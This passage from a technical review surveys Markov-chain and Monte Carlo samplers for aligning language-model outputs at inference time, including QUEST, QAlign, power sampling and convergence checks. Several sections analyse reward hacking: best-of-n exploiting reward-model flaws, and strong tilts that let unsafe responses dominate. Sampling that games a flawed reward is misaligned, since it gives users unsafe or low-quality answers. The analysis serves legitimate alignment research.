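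Prefetching leaves the chain's target and its number of steps alone and reduces only the waiting time. While a Metropolis-Hastings chain is still deciding about one candidate, the system already writes the candidates it would need next. PreSTO, a method from October 2026, prefetches likely branches in this way. The most predictable branch is usually rejection, after which the next candidate starts from the response the chain already has. A system can therefore write K candidates from the current response at once and go through them in order until it accepts one. If the acceptance rate is a, this covers

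(1 − (1 − a)^K)/a

steps on average in the time of one. With K = 8, that is 5.7 steps when the chain accepts one candidate in ten, but only 2.0 when it accepts half. A branch that follows an acceptance is harder to prepare, because the new candidate must exist up to the next cut before the model can continue from it. Prefetching thus helps most when a chain is moving slowly, and it throws away more text the better the chain moves.

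### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs before a response is complete | Main source of remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| Block-by-block Metropolis-Hastings | A score for unfinished text | Too few steps in the last stage |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | A score for unfinished text, or a learned estimate of L | Too few partial responses; lost openings do not return |
| Replica exchange between tilts | Nothing | No chain may ever produce a good response |
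| Replica exchange between lengths | A score for unfinished text | Too few exchanges |
| Backtracking walk | An estimate of L within a moderate factor | Too few steps, especially for poor estimates |
| Rollouts | Many continuations for every decision | Rare good continuations missing from the sample |
| Prefetching | Nothing | The same as for the chain it speeds up |

For a developer who has only an ordinary reward model, prefetching and replica exchange between tilts are the easiest methods to add to a suffix sampler. Neither helps when the reward is high only for responses the base model almost never writes. In that case, the sampler needs information about unfinished text, and a learned estimate of L is probably the most practical source.

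Token-by-token sampling passes errors in such an estimate straight into the output, whereas sequential Monte Carlo and the backtracking walk can correct them with more computation. A developer can also generate a first response with any of these methods, then run Metropolis-Hastings steps on complete responses using the true reward. Those steps never increase the total variation distance from the target, and they can reduce the error left by the faster method.

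## What have experiments with reward models shown?

Most of the experiments described so far targeted the power distribution, a formal grammar or a product of specialist models. The main tests of suffix resampling with a learned reward come from QUEST, on translation, and QAlign, on mathematics and general questions.

### Translation

Faria and colleagues tested QUEST on translating German and Russian to and from English, using two 7-billion-parameter models, Tower and ALMA. The reward came from CometKiwi-XL, a model trained to predict human ratings from the source text and the translation alone. They scored the results with another model, XCOMET-XL, which also uses a reference translation. Using a second model made it less likely that gains came from exploiting errors in the reward.

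In six of the eight combinations of model and direction, QUEST gave a better trade-off between quality and variety than independent sampling at temperatures from 0.2 to 1. With Russian, it raised the XCOMET-XL score by up to 2 points. From German to English it scored lower than independent sampling, although its translations had higher CometKiwi-XL rewards in every setting. It also did worse than independent sampling on longer source texts. Longer texts may need more steps, but Faria and colleagues think a poor reward is the more likely cause, because the quality models were not trained on long texts and the reward kept rising at every length.

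The chain found translations that the base model rarely produces. Many did not appear in a separate pool of 512 independent translations. For one sentence, Faria and colleagues also generated 25,000 candidates with each of three proposals. About half of the suffix rewrites had a higher reward than the starting translation, while single-token edits almost never did. But as β fell, the accepted rewrites started closer to the end of the translation. Many accepted candidates also repeated earlier text exactly, because once most of a sentence is there, the model gives nearly all the probability to one ending.

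These results mostly concern QUEST's main target, which leaves out the base model's probability. In a small comparison on English and Russian, the tilted target, which includes it, gave similar quality with slightly less variety.

### How QAlign chooses its answer

QAlign samples from the tilted target, but it doesn't return the last response of the chain. It returns the response that agrees most with all the others, a rule called minimum Bayes risk. For a chain y₀, …, y_T, it chooses the response y in the chain with the largest value of

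(1/(T + 1)) Σ u(y, y_t), with the sum over t from 0 to T

Here u measures how well two responses agree. For questions with a definite answer, Faria and Smith set u to 1 if the final answers match and 0 otherwise, which makes the rule a majority vote. For open-ended text they used ROUGE-1, a measure of how many words two texts share.

An accuracy score means something different when the answer is chosen by voting. Suppose the target gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 and each of three wrong answers 0.2. A single exact draw is right 40 per cent of the time, but a vote over many draws is almost always right. If the correct answer stayed at 0.4 but one wrong answer had a probability of 0.45, the vote would almost always be wrong.

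Accuracy after voting is therefore a poor measure of distance from the target. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.4 under the base model and 0.7 under the target, and each wrong answer is much less likely under both, voting would pick the correct answer even if the chain never moved away from the base model's distribution. The chain's total variation distance from the target would still be at least 0.3.

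Faria and Smith compared QAlign with three methods that use independent responses from the same base model:

- Best-of-n returns the response with the highest reward and takes no vote.
- Majority voting counts every response equally and ignores the reward.
- Weighted voting gives each response a weight proportional to exp(r/β) and adds up the weights for each answer. For open-ended text, it uses the weights in the average of u.

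Weighted voting and QAlign both approximate a vote under the tilted target, so with enough responses they give the same answer. Comparing them is therefore the best test of the chain itself.

### Mathematics with a specialised reward model

The first experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the base model. Faria and Smith trained a reward model from the same network on 64 pairs of the base model's solutions for each problem, and used the known answers to decide which solution in each pair was better. Each method then produced up to 4,096 solutions per problem.

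On GSM8K, QAlign's error rate kept falling as the budget grew. Majority voting improved at first but soon levelled off. Best-of-n was ahead of QAlign for a while, but its error rate then began to rise, a sign that it was selecting solutions that exploited flaws in the reward model. Weighted voting did well at small budgets but fell behind at large ones.

The second benchmark, GSM-Symbolic, varies the numbers in grade-school problems and adds irrelevant clauses. All the methods did worse there, and the two that use the reward on independent responses declined most. Faria and Smith suggest that the reward model had learned patterns specific to GSM8K. With enough computation, QAlign matched majority voting.

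Faria and Smith read this as a sign that QAlign can extract useful information from an unreliable reward. The bad reward did hurt QAlign less than it hurt best-of-n and weighted voting. But majority voting did just as well as QAlign without a reward model, so the reward brought no visible benefit on this benchmark. Faria and Smith also report that QAlign raised accuracy on GSM-Symbolic by 98 per cent relative to a single response, but voting alone can account for that increase.

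### A general reward model

The second experiment is closer to ordinary alignment. It uses Tülu 3, a family of models with public training data and code. Faria and Smith ran the samplers on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which had been trained to follow instructions but not yet on preferences, with the family's own reward model. They also tested Tülu-3-8B-DPO, which is the same model trained further with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that fits a model to preference data without a separate reward model. The reward model and the DPO model learned from the same preferences, so the experiment compares two ways of using them.

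Every method had 1,024 responses per question. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | MATH500 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Redux | IFEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 31.6 | 74.3 | 45.3 | 57.1 | 59.3 | 53.5 |
| Weighted voting | 53.0 | 85.2 | 46.1 | 62.2 | 49.5 | 59.2 |
| Majority voting | 49.4 | 86.3 | 43.7 | 59.4 | 72.6 | 62.3 |
| DPO model, majority voting | 55.8 | 87.9 | 45.4 | 62.7 | 76.2 | 65.6 |
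| QAlign | 58.0 | 87.8 | 51.5 | 62.5 | 75.4 | 67.1 |

TruthfulQA contains questions designed to mislead, MMLU-Redux tests general knowledge, and IFEval tests whether a response follows detailed instructions. IFEval is the open-ended benchmark, so "voting" there means choosing the response with the greatest word overlap with the others.

QAlign scored highest of the methods applied to the SFT model on all five benchmarks. Faria and Smith report that its average accuracy was 57 per cent higher than that of a single response, which implies that a single response averaged about 43 per cent. Majority voting reached 62.3 per cent without a reward model, so agreement among many responses accounts for about four fifths of the gain. Best-of-n is the only method in the table that doesn't combine responses, which explains much of its deficit.

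QAlign's lead over the DPO model is narrow. The DPO model with voting scored slightly higher on GSM8K, MMLU-Redux and IFEval. QAlign was ahead by 2.2 points (11 problems) on MATH500 and by 6.1 points on TruthfulQA. Without TruthfulQA, the averages would be 70.9 and 70.7. Overall, sampling did about as well as preference training on these benchmarks.

Whether QAlign or DPO uses less computation depends on how often people use the model. DPO training took about 1.75 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, which Faria and Smith leave out of their graphs. A QAlign chain of 1,024 responses of 300 tokens each takes roughly 5 × 10¹⁵ operations, assuming two operations per parameter for each new token in both the base model and the reward model. QAlign would therefore use as much computation as the DPO training after about 3,600 questions. The DPO model can also give a reasonable answer with a single response,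 whereas QAlign has to write its 1,024 responses one after another.

### How strong was the tilt?

Faria and Smith chose β so that the chain accepted about half of its candidates on GSM8K training problems, then used the same β for all the benchmarks with that reward model. That acceptance rate suggests that the target was not far from the base model.

For fresh candidates and Gaussian rewards, this acceptance rate corresponds to a σ/β of 0.95, a tilt that raises the average reward about as much as best-of-n does with three or four responses. This is only a rough inference, because QAlign's proposals keep part of the current response and so tend to change the reward less. If every part of a response instead contributes equally and independently to the variance of the reward, and the cut position is uniformly distributed, averaging the acceptance formula over cut positions gives a σ/β of about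 1.5, which is still mild.

The inference fails if the beginning of a response determines its reward. If only the first half mattered, every cut in the second half would leave the reward unchanged, and the chain would accept those candidates whatever the value of β. It could then accept half of its candidates under an extremely strong tilt while rarely changing the first half. An average acceptance rate also hides differences between prompts, and the rate may not be near one half on benchmarks other than GSM8K.

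Best-of-n, by contrast, selects harder as n grows. Faria and Smith derive the β at which the tilted target's most likely reward matches that of best-of-n. For Gaussian rewards with standard deviation σ, it satisfies

σ/β = √(2 log n) − (log log n + log 4π) / (2√(2 log n))

This gives σ/β = 3.1 for n = 1,024 and 3.5 for n = 4,096. Only the peak matches, because the spread of the rewards chosen by best-of-n shrinks as n grows, while the spread under the tilted target stays the same. Still, if QAlign's tilt was as mild as the acceptance rate suggests, the experiments compared mild tilting with very strong selection. Weaker selection might have done better than best-of-1,024 with the same reward model.

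### Why did QAlign beat weighted voting?

On average, QAlign scored 7.9 points higher than weighted voting, but 5.2 of those points come from IFEval, where weighted voting scored an oddly low 49.5. Weighted voting would be the same as majority voting (72.6) if all responses had equal weight, and the same as best-of-n (59.3) if the response with the highest reward had all the weight. Intermediate weights could produce a score below both, but Faria and Smith do not explain the result, and it may reflect a peculiarity of combining rewards with word overlap. On the other four benchmarks, QAlign's average lead was 3.3 points.

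Faria and Smith attribute the lead to the chain's ability to move towards better responses. Independent draws cannot do this, so weighted voting suffers when the base model seldom writes a high-reward response. A toy test of QUEST with GPT-2 provides some support. Faria and colleagues used a reward that depended only on summary length and favoured lengths that the model rarely produced. QUEST matched the intended distribution of rewards better than resampling independent summaries by reward did.

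This explanation requires a strong tilt, but the acceptance rate suggests a mild one. For Gaussian rewards, the effective sample size of n weighted responses is about n exp(−σ²/β²). With n = 1,024, that is about 410 at σ/β = 0.95 and about 110 at 1.5. Even 110 votes should be enough to identify the target's most common answer unless two answers are nearly tied. A chain used for the same vote would then do little better, particularly since its responses are correlated. Kurennoy and colleagues likewise found almost no difference between Metropolis-Hastings and weighted resampling when both used the same independent responses.

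QAlign led weighted voting by 5.0 points on MATH500 and 5.4 on TruthfulQA, compared with 2.6 on GSM8K, where Faria and Smith tuned β. The tilt may have been stronger on MATH500 and TruthfulQA. On harder questions, good responses may be rarer or differ more in reward from bad ones, which would leave weighted voting with fewer effective votes. The lead of only 0.3 points on MMLU-Redux does not support this pattern.

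QAlign may also have benefited from not reaching its target. Its average includes the first steps of the chain, which are close to the base model. If the code keeps only accepted responses, as one passage of the paper suggests, the best responses also get too few votes, because the chain stays at them longest and the repeats are not counted. Either effect weakens the tilt, which could help when the reward is unreliable. On GSM8K and IFEval, weighting by reward made voting worse, so a weaker tilt might well beat both equal weights and full weights. Weighting helped on the other three benchmarks, so this explanation fits less well there.

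Chance probably accounts for some of the difference. A lead of 5 points on MATH500 is 25 problems, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for these scores. But QAlign was ahead on all five benchmarks, which would be a little surprising if the methods were equally good.

Partial rewrites most likely helped on some questions, but these experiments cannot separate the size of their effect from the effects of β and incomplete convergence. Running weighted voting at several values of β would help separate these effects, as would measuring the accuracy of single responses taken late in the chain.

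### Questions about images

Jiang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models at Test Time*, extend suffix resampling to models that answer questions about images. They use no learned reward model. Their target combines the power distribution with three adjustments, and it can be written as a tilted target with β = 1 and the reward

r(y) = (α − 1) log p(y) + α Σ log s_t − Σ H_t + ℓ(y), with both sums over the tokens of y

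The number s_t compares the probability of token t with and without the image. It is 1 if the image makes the token at least as likely and smaller otherwise, so the reward penalises tokens that are more likely without the image. H_t is the entropy of the prediction for token t, and ℓ(y) increases with response length but discounts repetition. With the main settings, lengthening a response from 100 to 200 tokens without repetition raises ℓ by about 13.5 nats, which multiplies the response's target probability by more than 700,000 before the other terms reduce it.

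With Qwen2.5-VL-7B and α = 4, this target raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 52.0 to 54.6 per cent. Plain power sampling reached 53.4, so the adjustments added 1.2 points. Adding the image term alone brought the average to 53.8. Adding the entropy penalty alone lowered it to 51.3, apparently because it favoured confident mistakes, but the two together gave 54.5. The best comparison model trained from the same base by reinforcement learning scored 56.1.

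A second version, designed to generate less text, looks up similar questions in a memory of about 24,000 solved examples and follows the plan of reasoning that worked for them. It rewrites only the two most recent reasoning steps and raises α as the response gets longer. This version averaged 54.3 per cent. Because it leaves earlier steps fixed and changes α during generation, the convergence theorem doesn't apply to it.

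Both versions return a single response, so voting does not contribute to their scores. The full version used 22 to 24 times as many tokens as greedy decoding, and the guided version 15 to 18 times as many, counting each token twice because the model runs with and without the image. Jiang and colleagues also tested the full target on two other models, each with 8 billion parameters, and it raised accuracy by 1.6 to 7.9 points on two benchmarks. Their main results do not include best-of-n or voting at the same budget, so they do not show that a Markov chain was the best use of the extra computation.

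### Replication and larger models

No one appears to have published an independent replication of QAlign's results or tested the method on a model with more than 8 billion parameters. Faria and Smith's project published a summary in October 2025, but it presents the same experiments. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) describes the method, and llm-samplers, a public library of samplers, implements it (*Source code for llm_samplers.qalign*). The library runs ten steps by default, a much shorter chain than the one behind Faria and Smith's Tülu results, which used 1,024 responses.

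## How can one tell whether a chain has reached its target?

The total variation distance compares two distributions over all possible responses, but a run of the chain visits only some of them, and we know their target probabilities only up to the factor Z. Most practical checks therefore look for signs that a chain has not converged, and finding none does not prove that it has.

### Checks on the running chain

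The acceptance rate is the easiest quantity to record. A rate near zero means the chain has hardly moved from its start. A moderate rate shows that the chain is moving, though it may only be rewriting its last sentence. A falling rate can be a good sign. In the four-response example with fresh candidates, the rate falls from 77 per cent on the first step to 48 per cent in the long run, because by then most candidates are worse than the responses the chain has found.

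A trace plots a feature of the current response, such as its reward, against the step number. If the trace is drifting upwards, the chain has not converged, but a flat trace may mean either that the chain has converged or that it is stuck. Another check is to count how many accepted moves raise the reward and how many lower it. By detailed balance, a chain at its target does both equally often, so a chain that has accepted 60 increases and 5 decreases is still moving towards higher rewards.

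Successive responses resemble each other, so 1,000 steps carry less information than 1,000 independent draws. If ρ_k is the correlation between rewards k steps apart, the effective sample size of n steps is about

n / (1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …))

If a feature's autocorrelation at lag k is ρ_k = 0.9^k, 1,000 steps estimate its average about as precisely as 53 independent draws. This effective sample size is calculated only from responses the chain has visited, so it can be large even if the chain has thoroughly explored just one region. It also depends on the feature chosen, since rewards may vary freely while the opening sentence never changes.

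Running several chains from different starts is a stronger check. Gelman and Rubin proposed the usual statistic, R-hat, in 1992. Let V_w be the average variance of the reward within a chain, and V_b the variance of the chains' average rewards. For chains of n steps,

R-hat = √((n − 1)/n + V_b/V_w)

R-hat is close to 1 when the chains agree and well above 1 when they have settled in different regions. Common cut-offs are 1.1 and, more strictly, 1.01. The check works best if the starting points are more spread out than the target. Draws from the base model are the natural starting points for text, but they may all be of one kind.

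### A case in which every check passes

Suppose the base model complies with a harmful request 99.9 per cent of the time and refuses 0.1 per cent of the time. If the average of exp(r/β) is 3,000 times as high among refusals as among complying responses, the target gives refusals a probability of 0.75. Each response has 500 tokens, and the tenth token decides whether the model complies.

A developer draws four responses from the base model and runs a chain of 500 steps from each, with uniform cuts. Each step rewrites the tenth token with probability 0.02, and when it does, the new response is a refusal with probability 0.001. The 2,000 steps therefore propose an average of 0.04 refusals in total, and in about 96 per cent of such experiments no chain visits one.

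Suppose the chains otherwise move freely among the complying responses. They accept about half of their candidates, the traces level off, the autocorrelations fade, and R-hat is close to 1. Each chain's distribution has converged to the target restricted to complying responses, but its distance from the full target is about 0.75.

If the developer suspects that refusals matter, they can start one chain from a refusal written under a different prompt. That chain would stay among refusals, and R-hat would rise sharply. This would reveal a second region but not its share of the target, because chains that never cross between the regions can't be used to estimate their relative probability.

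Independent responses can provide that information. The 2,000 rewrites contain about as much text as 1,000 complete responses, and 1,000 draws from the base model would include at least one refusal 63 per cent of the time. Weighting those draws by exp(r/β) would give an average reward well above the chains' average. Swaps with flatter chains, as in Theodoropoulos and colleagues' sampler, would help only if one of those chains found a refusal first.

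### Exact answers on small problems

If responses are short and the vocabulary is tiny, one can list every response and compute the target exactly, as Kurennoy and colleagues did. Comparing samples with the exact target detects convergence to the wrong distribution, which comparing chains only with each other cannot do. For example, if a programmer leaves out QAlign's length factor, all the chains converge to the same wrong distribution and R-hat approaches 1. A test on a handful of responses of different lengths would reveal the mistake. However, one can infer little from success on ten-token responses about the number of steps needed for 1,000 tokens.

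### Bounds on log Z

The remaining obstacle to measuring the error is Z. If we can compute the probability μ(y) that a sampler returns y, then

KL(μ‖π) = E_μ[log μ(y) − log p(y) − r(y)/β] + log Z

We can estimate the first term by averaging over the sampler's outputs, so an upper bound on log Z gives an upper bound on the divergence. Zhao and colleagues bound log Z from both sides. In the simplest version of their method, we draw K responses from the base model, average exp(r/β) over them and take the logarithm. This underestimates log Z on average because the logarithm is concave. Replacing one of the K responses with an exact draw from the target gives an overestimate on average.

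In the four-response example, the bounds are as follows.

| Responses per estimate | Lower bound | True log Z | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 1.232 | 1.763 |
| 2 | 0.919 | 1.232 | 1.554 |

The KL divergence of weighted resampling's output from the target is at most the gap between the lower bound and log Z. With two responses, this gap is 0.313 nats. The same limit applies to an independence sampler that uses the same draws, because its output is never further from the target than weighted resampling's. The gap between log Z and the upper bound limits the divergence in the opposite direction, which is large when a sampler misses part of the target. Zhao and colleagues prove corresponding bounds for sequential Monte Carlo.

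In the refusal example, 100 draws from the base model usually contain no refusal. The lower estimate then looks stable but is about 1.4 nats too low. An exact draw from the target is a refusal three times out of four, and including a typical refusal raises the estimate by about 3.4 nats. The gap between the two estimates reveals the region that the running checks missed. Kurennoy and colleagues had no exact draws for full responses, so they could not bound the distance that remained after their correction.

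Exact draws are hard to get. Zhao and colleagues can simulate one when the target is the posterior for some observation, such as a rating. They draw a response from the base model and then a rating given that response, so the response is an exact sample from the target for that rating. For an ordinary reward model, rejection sampling can produce an exact draw by accepting draws from the base model with probability exp((r − r_max)/β). This requires knowing the maximum reward and takes W draws on average. A single exact draw gives a noisy estimate of log Z, but the chance that the estimate is more than t nats too low is at most exp(−t).

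Before the idea was used on language models, Grosse, Ancha and Roy (2016) applied it in *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo* to Markov chains that pass through a series of intermediate targets. They ran the chains forwards from the prior and backwards from an exact posterior sample, and used both sets of runs to bound the sum of the two KL divergences between the distribution of the chains' samples and the posterior. Their exact samples came from simulated data, so they also designed a protocol for checking whether the results apply to real data. A similar test of suffix resampling would need an exact draw from the tilted target.

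### Does power sampling converge?

Talwar and colleagues question whether samplers for the power distribution succeed because they approach their target. They ran Metropolis-Hastings chains for 400 steps, whereas those of Zhou and colleagues averaged about 12 proposals per MATH500 problem. As α increased, the chains run by Talwar and colleagues got stuck at responses with high log-probability, and almost every candidate they accepted was more probable than the current response. Talwar and colleagues compare this behaviour to greedy hill-climbing, in which the acceptance rule omits the correction for the proposal.

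Stagnation alone is weak evidence that a chain has not converged, because at α = 4 even a converged chain might seldom leave the best response it has found. A shortage of downhill moves would be better evidence, but Talwar and colleagues report neither the number of moves in each direction nor a comparison of chains from different starting points.

They also do not state the temperature at which the model wrote the candidates, and their interpretation depends on it. Suppose a new ending is 10 nats more probable than the old one under the base model, and α is 4. The target then adds 40 to log R. If the model writes endings at temperature 1, the proposal correction subtracts only 10, so omitting it changes little. At temperature 1/α, which Karan and Du used for reasoning, the correction cancels the whole 40 and leaves

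R = (product of Σ_v p(v|·)^α over the new ending) / (the same product over the old ending)

Power-SMC uses these same factors as weights, so the rule compares the model's certainty along the two endings. Omitting the correction would change the rule completely. The hill-climbing account seems to fit proposals at temperature 1 better than the sampler that Karan and Du tested.

Power-SMC, which grows and resamples a population of partial responses, provides more direct evidence. With 64 partial responses and α = 4, the effective sample size of the weights fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens. If the log weights were Gaussian, their standard deviation would be 1.4 nats. Talwar and colleagues note that the variance grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so over 1,000 tokens without resampling, the standard deviation would reach about 5.7 nats. By the earlier formula, typical target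 responses would then appear about once in ten million low-temperature draws.

Resampling resets the effective sample size to 64 even if many of the 64 samples are copies, so the number of distinct ancestors is more informative. By the end of generation, the population shared only six distinct prefixes. On one MATH500 question, the final responses also had almost the same log-probability at α = 1.5, 2 and 4, although the three targets differ.

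### How much does simple selection recover?

Talwar and colleagues then replaced Power-SMC's weighted resampling with a simple selection rule. Their method samples 16 responses in parallel at low temperature. After every 64 tokens, it keeps the four with the highest log-probability and copies them to get back to 16. The table gives per cent accuracy on MATH500 and GPQA Diamond. The last row shows a model trained towards the power distribution.

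| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline decoding | 39.0 / 28.6 | 73.1 / 35.9 | 38.9 / 29.1 |
| Low temperature | 63.1 / 31.4 | 75.4 / 35.1 | 41.7 / 29.4 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 / 31.9 | 76.9 / 35.8 | 46.6 / 28.0 |
| Best-of-n, total log-probability | 62.6 / 32.2 | 75.9 / 36.5 | 43.8 / 28.6 |
| Best-of-n, average log-probability | 67.2 / 32.2 | 77.0 / 36.5 | 43.8 / 28.7 |
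| Repeated selection | 70.0 / 29.7 | 76.9 / 32.6 | 45.6 / 26.5 |
| Trained model | none | 78.4 / 41.0 | 43.6 / 29.2 |

On MATH500, repeated selection achieved 80 to 100 per cent of Power-SMC's gain over low-temperature sampling. On GPQA Diamond, repeated selection scored below low-temperature sampling with all three models, but Power-SMC also showed little or no gain over low-temperature sampling there.

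Ordinary best-of-n recovered about half of the gain on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B when it selected by average log-probability per token. Selecting by total log-probability, the quantity that the power distribution favours, did slightly worse than a single low-temperature response. That result makes it doubtful that the gain comes from following the power distribution closely. But the table covers only three small models and two benchmarks, and it has no confidence intervals. It also has no row for Metropolis-Hastings, so the evidence against the chain comes from the traces.

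### Training towards the target

If a sampler converges poorly, its results don't show whether the power distribution itself would be useful. To find out, Talwar and colleagues trained models towards that distribution with Power-RLOO. They raised α in stages from 1.5 to 4, training for 200 steps at each stage. The model always sampled at temperature 1/α, so the added parameters only had to learn the lookahead correction that low-temperature sampling lacks.

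The training loss equals KL(μ‖π) − log Z, where μ is the trained model's distribution and π is the target. A falling loss shows that the model is getting closer to the target, but the remaining distance is unknown without an upper bound on log Z. Power-SMC has no comparable loss, because nobody can compute the probability that it returns a given response. The claim that the trained model is much more faithful than Power-SMC therefore rests mainly on the log-probabilities of the two methods' outputs for one question.

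The trained model had the highest accuracy on both benchmarks with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but scored below Power-SMC on MATH500 with Phi-3.5-mini. With Qwen2.5-7B, training collapsed to very short answers, so there is no score. Talwar and colleagues attribute the collapse to the target itself.

The target itself could cause such a collapse. Suppose a base model gives one fixed short answer with probability 1/1,000 and otherwise writes 300 tokens, with a probability of about 97 per cent on its top choice for each. When the probabilities are raised to the fourth power, each token contributes a factor of about 0.9 to the combined weight of the long responses, which comes to 0.9³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The short answer has a weight of (1/1,000)⁴, or 10⁻¹², so under the power distribution it is about 50 times as likely as all the long responses together.

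Talwar and colleagues conclude that existing samplers avoid short answers because the samplers do not converge. Karan and Du's results are compatible with this. On MATH500, their sampler's responses averaged 679 tokens, compared with 600 for the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. But they used a different model, and the collapse could also be partly a failure of training. Starting a Metropolis-Hastings chain from one of the short answers would help settle the question.

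*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports another kind of degenerate output, from a run of Karan and Du's sampler with Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME problems. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2 to 22.4 per cent, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7 to 13.1 per cent. Repetition lowers a response's probability very little under the power distribution because the model is nearly certain of each repeated token. On 30 problems from 2025, the sampler solved 13.8 per cent, compared with 9.6 per cent for ordinary sampling and 13.3 per cent for greedy decoding. On 90 earlier problems, it solved 10.0 per cent, the same as ordinary sampling.

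### Replies and related evidence

No one appears to have published a direct reply to Talwar and colleagues. The closest thing to a counterargument is a matched-budget comparison by Zhou and colleagues, in which their entropy-cut chain scored higher than ordinary best-of-n in all six settings. In three of the six, choosing the low-temperature response with the highest average log-probability was worse than taking a single low-temperature response. With Qwen3-8B-Base on MATH500, for example, choosing this way scored 74.4 per cent, while a single response scored 77.6 per cent. Picking likely text is therefore not always enough. But Zhou and colleagues did not test repeated selection, the strongest competing method on MATH500 in Talwar and colleagues' study. Their chain could also have scored higher because it was better at finding likely responses, without being close to the power distribution.

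*More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) reports close agreement between repeated runs of Power-SMC and a weighted vote over responses from the base model. This agreement is a useful check because the two methods approximate the same target in different ways, but it doesn't prove convergence, since both can miss the same rare responses. At a high exponent, a few very likely responses may also determine both results, as one would expect from Talwar and colleagues' account.

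### Better scores and convergence

Several studies chose the number of steps by watching accuracy. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares 10 and 12 steps per block on MATH500, finds that its method's accuracy changes by −0.6, +0.1 and −0.5 percentage points on three models, and concludes that 10 steps are sufficient. That may be true for accuracy, but accuracy would also change little if the chain were slow and still far from its target. In the earlier example with two approaches, a chain with uniform cuts needed 1,739 steps to come within 0.05 of its target. Its distance from the target would be 0.59 at step 10 and would fall by only about 0.002 by step 12.

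A chain can also get closer to its target without becoming more accurate. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, give a formula for how the average of any feature f changes with the exponent of the power distribution:

d E[f]/dα = Cov(f, log p)

Both the average and the covariance are taken over responses to one prompt, drawn from the power distribution. If f is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, a higher exponent raises accuracy only when correct responses tend to be more probable than incorrect ones. Zenn and Geiping compared eight decoding methods on six benchmarks and found that, among responses to the same prompt, correctness was often only weakly related to probability. Methods that produced more probable text were not consistently more accurate. Zenn and Geiping tested Power-SMC and Ji and colleagues' method, but no Metropolis-Hastings chain.

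### What carries over to a learned reward

The argument about plateaus applies to any target, and so does the covariance formula, with 1/β in place of α and the reward in place of log p. Accuracy under a reward-tilted target can therefore rise or fall as a chain converges, depending on how well the reward ranks the responses to the prompt.

A chain behaves like a hill climber when differences in reward are large compared with β. With fresh candidates, a chain accepts a response whose reward is one standard deviation σ below the current one with probability exp(−σ/β). This probability is 37 per cent for σ/β = 1, 0.7 per cent for σ/β = 5, and about one in ten trillion for σ/β = 30, the ratio given earlier for a power distribution over long text. QAlign's acceptance rate of about one half suggests that it did not stagnate in this way, at least on average.

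Power-SMC's weights are also less likely to collapse under a mild tilt by a learned reward, unless the spread of rewards grows with length. The preference for very short answers comes from using log-probability as the reward. A learned reward could instead favour long answers, or some other feature overvalued in its training data.

Convergence is easiest to test when the tilt is mild. In the earlier example, where the largest weight is at most 148, rejection sampling needs at most 148 draws on average to produce one exact response. A developer could collect a few hundred exact responses for some test prompts, use them to bound log Z, and compare their rewards, lengths and openings with those from the chain. As the tilt gets stronger, exact responses soon require too many draws to be practical. The developer can still start chains from different openings, but their agreement would not prove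 that they had covered every region of the target.

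## Would a converged chain give aligned responses?

If the chain's output followed the tilted target exactly, any remaining bad responses would come from the target itself, and running the chain longer would not remove them. The target can include bad responses because the tilt is too weak to suppress them or because the reward model scores them too highly.

### How many bad responses remain

An exponential tilt makes low-reward responses rarer but never impossible. Suppose that a fraction b of the base model's responses are unsafe, that all safe responses have the same reward, and that all unsafe ones score d lower. Under the target, the odds of an unsafe response are

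b/(1 − b) × exp(−d/β)

With b = 0.1 and d = 3, the target gives unsafe responses a probability of 0.55 per cent at β = 1 and 0.03 per cent at β = 0.5. A service that answered a million such prompts would still return about 5,500 unsafe responses at β = 1 and 275 at β = 0.5. Lowering the probability to one in a million would require a β of about 0.26.

Lowering β hardly changes how much sampling is needed in this example, because the base model already writes a safe response nine times in ten. But real rewards also vary among safe responses, for reasons such as style and detail, and a smaller β amplifies those differences too. If the rewards within the safe and unsafe groups are each Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the unsafe shares stay the same, but exp(KL(π‖p)), the rough number of fresh responses needed, rises from 2 at β = 1 to 8 at β = 0.5 and 1,800 at β = 0.26. Rejecting every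 unsafe response, as the grammar-constrained samplers do with invalid text, would avoid this increase, but it requires a classifier that recognises all of them.

The remaining share also depends on how widely the unsafe rewards are spread. Faria and Smith derive what happens when the rewards form two Gaussian clusters with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. Before normalisation, the tilt multiplies the probability of cluster i by

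exp(μᵢ/β + σᵢ²/(2β²))

As β shrinks, the second term outgrows the first, so the cluster with the wider spread ends up with all the probability, whatever its mean. The table compares the previous example with one where the unsafe rewards have a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1.

| β | Unsafe share, equal spreads | Unsafe share, wider unsafe spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.03% | 0.33% |
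| 0.25 | 0.00007% | 1.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.000003% | 17% |

In the last column, unsafe responses still score 3 lower on average, but a few of them score higher than almost any safe response. Once β is below about 0.4, strengthening the tilt makes the output less safe. Real rewards have a maximum, so the Gaussian formula cannot hold for arbitrarily small β, but safety may start to fall well before the maximum has much effect.

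### A fixed target and a moving one

This reversal is a case of over-optimisation, or reward hacking. Past some point, pushing a learned reward higher lowers the quality it is meant to measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton documented the pattern in 2022. Faria and Smith cite that work as evidence that searching for ever higher rewards fails, and propose sampling from a fixed target distribution instead.

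Under the approximation for Gaussian rewards, the tilt that matches best-of-n strengthens from σ/β = 2.2 at n = 64 to 4.8 at n = 1,000,000. Sampling more responses therefore moves best-of-n to a stronger tilt, whereas running a Markov chain for more steps brings it closer to a fixed target.

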